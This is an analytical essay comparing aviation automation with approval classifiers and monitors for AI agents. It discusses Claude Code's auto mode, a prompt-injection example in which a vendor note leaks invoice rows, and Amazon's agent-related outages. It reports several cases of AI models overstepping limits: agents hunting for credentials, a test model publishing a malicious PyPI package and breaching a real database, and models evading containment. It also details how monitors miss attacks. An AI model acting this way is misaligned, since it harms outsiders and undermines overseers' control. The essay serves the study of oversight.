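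Automation often has operational or financial benefits besides safety. Airlines adopted autopilots and flight directors largely because they allowed landings in poor visibility, and they also improved safety. The Washington Metro expected automatic driving to shorten trips. Simulator training rarely brings in money, which puts it at a disadvantage even when it would prevent as many accidents as automation.

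Cost is the best-supported explanation for what airlines buy, but it does not explain the Buncefield reforms. Regulators demanded overfill protection to prevent another explosion, and it doesn't help a depot sell more petrol.

### Who gets the blame

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

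US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and give the pilot final authority over it, and courts have consistently upheld this. Elish argues that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it disconnects as designed and the pilot then loses control, there is no mechanical fault under the certification standards, so the blame falls on the pilot.

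In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car, a Volvo, killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognize the pedestrian correctly, and the Volvo's built-in automatic braking was off while that software was driving. But the local police chief suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

These cases better explain why a company might keep a person nominally in charge than why it adds automation. If the operator takes the blame, the manufacturer has less reason to replace the operator or to provide better controls. Fear of lawsuits can also suppress information. US airlines planned to begin sharing safety data in January 1996, but the first exchange did not take place, mainly because of legal concerns.

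Operators do not always get the blame. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Indonesian investigators also blamed design flaws, among other causes, for the Lion Air crash. Elish relies mainly on news coverage of a few accidents and does not examine legal liability in detail, so the argument applies more to public reputation than to what companies pay in court.

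### Airbus limits and Boeing overrides

Airbus and Boeing have different stated policies on who should have final authority. Airbus sets hard limits in normal law, while Boeing's principle is that the pilot has final authority, so the 777 has only soft limits.

Hard limits have a practical advantage in an emergency. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick fully back, and the computers will hold the aircraft close to its best climb without stalling it. A pilot with soft limits has to judge how hard to pull, and may get it wrong. But if the computers are acting on a false reading, the pilot may need to exceed a limit that should not be there, which only soft limits allow.

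Accident records do not establish whether hard or soft limits are safer. Airbus's figure for loss-of-control accidents compares aircraft with and without envelope protection, so it does not show how the two kinds of limit differ. Comparing all Airbus aircraft with all Boeing aircraft would not help either, because the 737 lacks the 777's fly-by-wire protections.

Fatal crashes are also too rare for a precise comparison. Suppose two companies' aircraft each make 100 million flights, with the same true rate of one fatal crash per 10 million, so each company should have about 10 crashes. Chance alone would produce a gap of six or more, such as 7 crashes against 13, about one time in five.

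Airbus and Boeing both depart from their stated policies. Airbus aircraft drop their hard limits in alternate law, which pilots can trigger themselves. Boeing installed MCAS, which worked against the pilots' commands. Hollnagel and Dekker note that pilots and airlines did not know it existed. MAX pilots kept final authority only in that they could switch off the trim motor, which did not save the Ethiopian crew.

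Pilots may also overestimate how well automation protects them. The FAA team reported that many crews believed automatic flight systems would always keep the aircraft within its normal limits, when some of these systems could fly it too slowly or too fast. In two accidents, pilots already in trouble turned to the autopilot for help.

### The airlines that kept the old software

Airlines sometimes refuse new automation. In 2026 several US airlines declined to use the 737 MAX's latest flight-management software, which helps the crew follow a planned route. CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* describes a fault in which an automatic guidance function may disengage, under certain conditions, if pilots abandon a landing and change the planned route.

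According to TechSpot's *Southwest and United don't want Boeing's newest 737 MAX software*, both airlines asked Boeing to deliver new aircraft with an earlier version of the software. Alaska Airlines and American Airlines were not using the affected version either. Aviation Week's *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing* reports that Boeing went back to older software for its deliveries.

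The fault was only one of the airlines' concerns. Ostrower (2026) reports in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* that US airlines had avoided the new software for years because of numerous glitches, and preferred a version nearly a decade old. They evidently thought known limitations were easier to manage than new faults.

This is evidence against the idea that the industry always accepts more automation. But airlines rather than designers made the decision, and the version they kept is also automation. The problem was also a software fault rather than false data. Boeing still followed the usual sequence of a procedure first and software later. It reminded crews of existing procedures and planned a corrected version for early 2028.

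The FAA decided in October that the fault was not a safety risk. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue*, the agency reasoned that pilots remain in control when the problem occurs. Ostrower reports that the FAA also considered the indications to the crew clear. The agency was therefore willing to rely on pilots here, although after the MAX crashes it would not rely on them to respond quickly to a moving stabilizer. The two decisions are consistent because losing a guidance function does not push the nose down. However, the loss adds work during an abandoned landing, when the crew is close to the ground and already busy.

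Designers and regulators have also chosen less automation. Boeing reduced the power of MCAS, Airbus and EASA removed L104, and US nuclear regulators decided against a system that would have closed off stuck relief valves automatically. These decisions show that engineers don't always respond with more automation.

### The safety record

The strongest defence of added automation is that flying became safer as automation spread. Norman observed in 1989 that accident rates had been falling and that the decline closely followed the introduction of automatic equipment. In 1996 the FAA team found that highly automated airliners generally had a better safety record than the previous generation. Elish also accepts that automation has made air travel significantly safer. Designers' preference for automation is hard to dismiss as prejudice when its critics and regulators agree that it has coincided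 with safer flying.

We can't tell from aviation's safety record how much of the improvement came from automation, because engines, air traffic control and pilot training changed over the same decades. A good average also doesn't mean that every addition helped. If one function prevents 20 accidents and another causes two, there are still 18 fewer accidents, and the harmful function is easy to overlook. The industry was highly automated and had an excellent safety record when MCAS was introduced, and nothing in that record indicated that MCAS was dangerous.

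The record also combines automation that acts with automation that informs. Woods and Sarter praise the moving map in modern cockpits because it lets pilots see where the aircraft is going and notice trouble at a glance. The map helps pilots decide, whereas stall protection overrules them. A lower accident rate does not show how much each kind contributed.

Most importantly, airliners achieved this record with pilots on board. Nobody knows how many flights ended safely because the crew noticed and corrected a problem, since airlines and regulators count accidents far more thoroughly than they count these corrections.

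## Should a person or a classifier approve an AI agent's actions?

When an AI agent is about to delete files or send data, a person or another program can check the action first. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic shifted most of this checking from users to a *classifier* in its coding agent, Claude Code. The classifier is a model that sorts each action into "allow" or "block". In Anthropic's main experiment, the classifier blocked 89 percent of dangerous commands and people blocked 14 percent. But people in the experiment judged a single command in the middle of a coding session, and some evidence suggests that people judge better when a prompt explains an action's consequences. By contrast, Amazon reportedly required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes in March 2026, though the company denies having such a rule.

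### How a vendor's note can redirect an agent

The user's request, a web page and the output of a program all reach a language model as text, and the model has to work out which text to obey. Prompt injection exploits this. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give an example:

1. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only.
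2. A note from a vendor contains planted instructions, which lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
3. The agent asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The user has already approved the auditor and the email tool, and the file name looks ordinary. Nothing in the final request shows that the file contains what the user wanted to keep private.

The vendor's note is a corrupted input because it arrives as normal text and misstates what the agent should do. Engineers can estimate how often floats jam and how often two will jam together, but an attacker who writes a false message can keep rewriting it until it works. A message that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the others too.

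Agents can also do harm when everything they have read is true. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases of "overeager" behaviour, in which the agent understood the user's goal but went further than the user would have allowed. One agent met a login error and began searching files for credentials that belonged to other people or other tasks. A check on actions can stop both overeager behaviour and prompt injection, so evidence that such a check works isn't always evidence that it protects against false data.

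### Why people approve almost everything

Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. When Anthropic introduced the classifier, users were accepting 93 percent of these permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 98 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 98 percent. Users' settings are better evidence that they were tired of the approval prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

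Researchers call this *approval fatigue*. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or in a hurry, and may not want the system to make the same decision alone next time.

The prompts can also give too little information to help a user who does read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script may contain any code. Much like the supervisors at Buncefield, the user has the formal right and the means to refuse, but lacks the information to decide whether to do so.

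### How auto mode works

Anthropic introduced the classifier in March 2026 as an optional setting called auto mode. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that by 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as sessions run by a script. In October Anthropic also announced it as the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

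Auto mode handles an action in the following steps:

1. A detector scans each web page, file or program output before the agent reads it. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the detector adds a warning. The agent still reads the text.
2. When the agent proposes an action, fixed rules allow low-risk ones, such as searching files or editing them inside the project folder. The user's own rules also apply, unless they are broad enough to let any code run.
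3. The classifier gives a quick yes or no on everything else, including shell commands and web requests. Its instructions are to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier reasons through the case and decides again.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there is no user to ask, the session ends.

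The classifier has more than 20 default rules for what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security (for example by turning off logs), running code from untrusted sources, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. Anthropic has since added actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

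In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

Most of these steps add automation. The return to manual approval withdraws some of it, and it has the weakness Bainbridge described, because the user takes over a session that has already gone wrong and that they may not have been watching.

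### What the classifier is not allowed to read

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and also removes the pages and files the agent has read. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send passwords to a web address, and the agent tries to follow it. The classifier can block the action without seeing the file, because the user didn't ask for it.

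Process plants keep the same separation between an overfill switch and the ordinary float. But if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent picks a job number from a list, the separation prevents the classifier from checking whether that job belongs to the user. The separation is also incomplete. The first version of the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same family as the agents it checked, so the two may miss some of the same problems.

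Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step cuts false alarms about twentyfold, but it more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through. Anthropic accepted the additional misses to avoid constant interruptions. If 100 of every 100,000 actions were dangerous, the full system would stop 83 of them, along with about 400 harmless actions. The quick check alone would stop about 93 of them, along with nearly 8,500 harmless actions.

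Even with the full system, about five of every six blocks in this example would be false alarms. If every block went to the user, most prompts would again concern harmless actions, so it matters that the agent can try another approach by itself.

The 17 percent figure also comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. For instance, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

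### One dangerous command each

For the August decision, Anthropic compared auto mode with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

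Anthropic reports that people blocked 143 commands and the classifier blocked 937. The classifier stopped 800 that people had approved, and people stopped six that the classifier had allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

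People caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5 percent. They caught 13.6 percent overall, so they should have caught about 16 of these if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. The gap is unlikely to be chance. The commands that fooled the classifier seem to have been harder than average for people too, so the two checks were less independent than a designer would want. Letting either one stop a command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 percent with the classifier alone to 89.6 percent.

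A popular compromise is to have the classifier flag suspicious actions and a person make the final decision. The table shows that if these testers had decided on the 937 commands the classifier blocked, and had answered as they did in the experiment, they would have let 800 run. A warning would probably have made them more careful, but it would have had to change most of their answers for them to block as many commands as the classifier does on its own.

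The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. The decline resembles what psychologists found in people watching dials, but fatigue may not explain all of it. A tester who clicks through prompts without reading reaches the fiftieth sooner, so careless testers may account for more of the late results. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when the dangerous command would appear.

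### How far the experiment can be trusted

Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains if people let it run longer. The company reports that users of auto mode on its business plans submit about 25 percent more code changes. As of early December 2026, nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the experiment.

The testers had less to lose than ordinary users, because the code was not theirs and the environment existed only for the study. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. However, knowing about the evaluation may have made the testers more careful than usual.

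Anthropic also does not state how many different dangerous commands it used. With 1,000, the 89 percent would cover a wide range of dangers, but with only ten, the classifier may have failed on just one, and that one confusing command may explain the apparent link between its mistakes and people's. Nor does Anthropic report how many harmless commands the classifier and the people each blocked during the study. The staff data suggest that the classifier rarely blocks harmless actions, but those data come from different sessions.

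Most of these problems affect the size of the gap but not its direction. If developers working on their own projects caught three times as much as the testers, they would still catch only about 41 percent, and they would have to catch more than six times as much to match the classifier. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the classifier does better than people who click through prompts. It provides little evidence about someone who reads every command closely, and Anthropic wrote when it launched auto mode that for such a person the change is "arguably a regression".

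### Flagged sessions

For its second comparison, Anthropic used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from users who allow the company to analyse their data. A model graded the harm in each session. In 6.3 percent of the manual sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions, the agent took an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database.

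These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not measure the risk of an ordinary session. Suppose users ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety system flagged 100 manual sessions and 260 auto mode sessions. Each mode would have had about six seriously harmful sessions, and auto mode would be no safer. Anthropic reports neither the number of flagged sessions nor the total number of sessions.

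Users also chose the mode themselves. Anthropic recommends manual review for important changes to live systems. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll-software company Gusto, says he leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual review works well.

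### Attacks on the agent

Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections, ten times each, on several models in July 2026. A successful attack would have led to irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data:

| Agent and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude models, auto mode | 0% |
| Claude models, no permission checks | 0.09% |
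| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review | 5.83% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |

Auto mode contributed little to the result of zero successful attacks, because the three Claude models resisted all but about two of 2,160 attacks without any permission checks, assuming that each model faced all 720. OpenAI's reviewer had more attacks to stop, and it prevented about two thirds of those that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer before Anthropic published the results.

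The attackers had tuned their messages against an older Claude model, so none of the models in the table had faced these exact attacks in training or testing. But the attackers did not then adapt their messages to auto mode, as a determined criminal would. The test also did not include people, so it does not compare auto mode with permission prompts.

In a separate trial, Apollo Research, a British AI-safety organization, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 percent of them. Anthropic responded by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Its overall miss rate fell to 7 percent.

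### What people are asked

Claude Code sometimes presents a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39 percent of these plans but only 3 percent of single actions. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because they have spotted a danger, so the two rates do not measure how well people protect themselves. The rates do suggest that people read plans, which come at the start, use ordinary language, and cover something the user has an opinion on. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products instead show one raw command on a single line, which gives the user the least information of any common format.

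Hossain and colleagues tested whether better prompts help. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from a simulated agent, half of them malicious, and divided the volunteers among four designs:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
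| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last design shows the user their instruction, "summary totals only", and a statement that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows. The user no longer has to work this out from the log.

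Designs that gave more information clearly had fewer unsafe approvals. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain, because the difference between the last two designs could be chance. Stating it did not help with violations that depended on several earlier steps, where each of those two designs led to seven unsafe approvals out of 30.

Even with a short description, these volunteers blocked 45 percent of the unsafe requests, while Anthropic's testers blocked 14 percent. Half the requests the volunteers saw were malicious, which would keep anyone alert. In real work such requests are rare, so better prompts would probably help less than the table implies. Each prompt also takes 33 seconds, which is reasonable for a few important decisions but not for every command, since 200 prompts a day would take a user nearly two hours.

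### When the person can overrule the classifier

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, and seven of them went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

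People asked to review every action blocked 59.6 percent of the unrequested ones. A second group reviewed only the actions that a model had flagged, and blocked 53.9 percent. The model had flagged all seven unrequested actions, so people in this group had the chance to refuse every one that went through. Seeing ten prompts instead of 18 did not make them noticeably more careful.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The group blocked only about 40 percent of the unrequested actions, mostly because members approved such actions when the assistant asked.

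If the model had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all seven unrequested actions, but also three that the user's tasks required. People may also have been right to approve some of the unrequested actions. Most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. A classifier can compare an action with the user's request, but only the user can decide whether they want something they didn't ask for.

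In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) object that commercial agents often force users to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they can barely control. Auto mode partly addresses this by letting users add their own rules and name the systems they trust. For instance, an engineering manager at the health-technology company Garner Health configured it not to approve messages to other people.

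An automatic check can also work without a language model. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where each file's contents came from and compares the agent's next action with the user's restrictions. In 120 attacks on one small model, blocking every action the monitor flagged or could not assess cut harmful outcomes from 52 to six. Completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. But when the monitor's records had gaps, it blocked many more legitimate tasks, and the completion rate was only about 77 percent. A design that stops whenever its data are in doubt is practical only if the data are usually good.

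### Amazon's outages

In mid-December 2025, a tool that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, use to track their costs was interrupted for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed access controls, because the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. The Stack reports that AWS then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

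Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents within a week in March 2026, one of which kept customers from checking out for about six hours. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the site's infrastructure, asked engineers to attend a normally optional weekly meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times reported that his briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a series of incidents, and that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change.

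Amazon calls the report of new approval requirements false. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that the Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing document, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Amazon may have wanted to hide the problem, or the first draft may have been wrong.

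Amazon says that in that one incident, an AI tool gave an engineer inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki, and the engineer followed it. Amazon blames a user error that its systems allowed to have too broad an impact, and says the cause was unrelated to AI. But the events it describes are plainly a case of corrupted input, even though the wiki page looked like any other and no attacker had touched it.

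Neither part of a system like auto mode would be well suited to catch this. A detector that looks for planted instructions would find none in an old wiki page. The classifier reviews what an agent does, but here a person made the change. That person was the last check and had no reason to doubt the advice. A senior engineer might have remembered that the system had changed since someone wrote the page. The best argument for the reported rule is that such knowledge may not be written down anywhere a model can read it.

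A sign-off should also work better than a permission prompt, because the reviewer judges a finished change before it goes live and isn't the person who asked for it. But if a senior engineer reviews five changes a day from each of four colleagues, and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take five hours a day. The engineer will soon be tempted to skim.

AWS's advice to customers, *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, recommends that people decide on actions with serious consequences, such as changing valuable live data or making payments. It warns that people who have to approve everything will do so by reflex and take the blame for a task they were bound to fail at. This is close to Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. AWS gives priority to fixed limits on which tools and data an agent can reach, enforced by software outside the model. Narrower permissions would have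 stopped the deletion in December whether or not anyone was paying attention.

Amazon may have had a different rule. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, in which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews. This doesn't necessarily contradict Amazon's denial, because the reported rule applied to all changes, not specifically to engineers who use AI. But a second review adds little if both reviewers consult the same outdated wiki.

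The reset was designed to be temporary. Afterwards, in an October memo that Terkowitz (2026) published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Amazon's engineering leaders told its software engineers to adopt AI as soon as possible and to judge their work by its long-term results.

Amazon has not published figures that would show whether any of these reviews prevented outages. A good measure would be the share of changes that cause an outage before and after March, with AI-assisted changes counted separately. Comparing the number of outages would not be enough, because that number also depends on how many changes engineers make.

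## Which lesson is AI alignment practice absorbing?

In 2026, AI models under test at Anthropic and OpenAI broke into the computer systems of real organizations. Both companies responded mostly with automatic monitors, tighter isolation from the internet and quicker ways to stop a model. They left slower decisions to people, such as whether to go ahead with a training run and when a model is ready for wider use. AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems behave as people intend, are similarly split. Some are building AI that supervises other AI, while others want people to remain able to check AI's work.

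### The simulation that was real

Anthropic tests how well its models can hack before it releases them. In one kind of test, a capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a secret from a target machine. In four incidents, the prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In September Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real systems in seven runs of these exercises, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours.

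The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. A document in the exercise mentioned that a fictional user regularly installed a software package. Nobody had registered the package's name on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, so Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name. Fifteen outside computers installed it, all apparently run by security companies that scan new packages. One leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

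The statement about the internet was a corrupted input. It was an ordinary but false sentence in the instructions, where a model normally finds reliable information. Unlike the water tank's controller, Mythos 5 had many other observations, and most of them contradicted the sentence.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's commands, one at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognized such signs only about 1 percent of the time. In 72 percent of cases it described the results as part of the simulation, and in the rest it didn't address whether the system was real. When security scanners installed the model's package, it assumed they were scripted actors in the exercise.

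The Lufthansa A321's computers also rejected correct data that disagreed with false data, but they could only follow a fixed rule, whereas Mythos 5 could have tested the premise and never did so systematically. In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model did run tests, wrongly concluded that it had reached a complete replica of the internet, and kept attacking. It stopped as soon as it realized its mistake, but that may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran parts of the session.

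More evidence would probably not have stopped Mythos 5 either. Anthropic edited the session record to add signs that the systems were real, such as genuine security certificates, and let the model continue from there. In reruns that began just before it committed to the PyPI plan, the model acknowledged that the target might be real about 88 percent of the time with these edits, up from about 11 percent without them. It still went outside the exercise in about 45 percent of reruns, the same as without the edits. Only a line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and it still looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of those reruns.

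Mythos 5 therefore had a problem with its goals as well as its data, since it put solving the exercise ahead of avoiding harm to outsiders. Anthropic calls this recklessness. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had disclosed the first three cases in July, when the company thought they were closer to operational failures. It later decided it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs.

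The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. Clues that nobody had authorized the attack made the model much less likely to continue. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after finding that it could not abort its task. Giving agents a way to abort would be an easy improvement, because it would let them withdraw when they have doubts.

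OpenAI's incident in July had a different cause. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during an internal cybersecurity test. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A more accurate prompt would not have prevented this, because the controls were in place and the models got around them.

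### Who decides after the changes

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), both from August, describe the companies' early repairs. In November OpenAI published a fuller account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarizes in detail. The main changes differ in who or what makes the decision:

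| Change | Who or what decides | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's live classifier for tests | The classifier blocks the action and ends the task, then alerts a person | Added automation |
| OpenAI's monitoring of training and tests | Software raises the alarm; staff decide whether to pause | Added automation, with people deciding |
| OpenAI's automatic stop if a model in research reaches the internet | The monitoring system | Added automation |
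| Isolation from the internet | Engineers, in advance | Limit |
| Models that attack the containment to find weaknesses | Models search; engineers repair | Added automation |
| OpenAI's central halt | Staff or a monitor give the order; software carries it out | Restored authority and added automation |
| Paused training | Company leaders | People's decision |
| Reviews before wider use | Senior staff, with a board committee overseeing them | Right of approval |

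Isolating the test environment fixes the false premise most directly, because it makes the statement "you have no internet access" true. Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also asks outside testers to check the isolation before every test and to make sure each exercise has a solution, since a model facing an impossible task tends to look for a way around it.

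Anthropic also now tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". Unlike a claim, an instruction can't be false, though a model can disobey it. It is less certain how long a model will keep following it. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted targets just before Mythos 5 was about to do something harmful, the model stopped 90 percent of the time, but this fell to 40 percent when three of the model's own turns came in between. These reminders came after the attack had begun, and an instruction at the start might prevent a model from attacking at all. But that instruction might have to last through a session as long as Mythos 5's, which had more than 1,800 actions.

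Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. But it built them after it knew about the failures, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds, as with Boeing's tests on old flight records. Anthropic also found that a monitor that reads sessions afterwards accepted the model's false premise in the Mythos 5 case, so a second AI is not automatically an independent check.

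### Thirty-five seconds and two and a half hours

OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff from the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

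On 20 September an agent in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours, then paused the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. If this counted as one of the most serious alerts, the staff missed their target by about two hours.

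A faster stop button would have made little difference to that delay. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's central halt, which stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or about 0.4 percent of two and a half hours. The system also spares researchers from each having to build a working stop function into their own programs, because it acts on the infrastructure that runs the models. At Buncefield, by contrast, nobody had connected the emergency button on the screen. Output also stops if the system itself fails, just as a shutdown valve that needs power to stay open closes when the power fails.

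A week after the September incident, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for documenting safety before training continues. *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the guidelines include an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. That rule alone would not have helped on 20 September, because a person started reviewing the alert within minutes. By November OpenAI had a stricter rule that makes the system stop the job itself when it detects that a model in research has reached the internet.

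OpenAI took one decision away from people because they had been too slow, which fits the claim that engineers respond with more automation. But Bainbridge also recommended this for processes that are simple and cheap to stop. An interrupted training job can wait safely while people investigate, as a petrol tank can with its valve closed. A mistaken stop wastes computing time and delays research, while a mistaken decision to continue may harm an outsider.

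People kept more control over decisions that take days or weeks. In August OpenAI reported that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. Anthropic paused some tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. In its September guidelines, it also proposes that several senior managers, such as the chief scientist and the head of safety, each be able to veto a training run.

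Giving several people a veto helps only if they can notice different things. If three managers would each stop a dangerous run half the time, and their judgements were independent, at least one would stop it 87.5 percent of the time (1 − 0.5³). But they all read the same safety document, so an error in it could mislead all three, and they all work for a company that wants the model finished.

Anthropic's experience is a further reason not to assume that human review corrects the machine's mistakes. In April, before the incidents were known, it froze changes to its training environments and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. In some cases, automated monitors had correctly flagged a faulty environment and human reviewers had dismissed the warning. The company is now making such warnings harder to dismiss. In February, it had also rolled back three days of training after a model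 began writing notes to a nonexistent reviewer.

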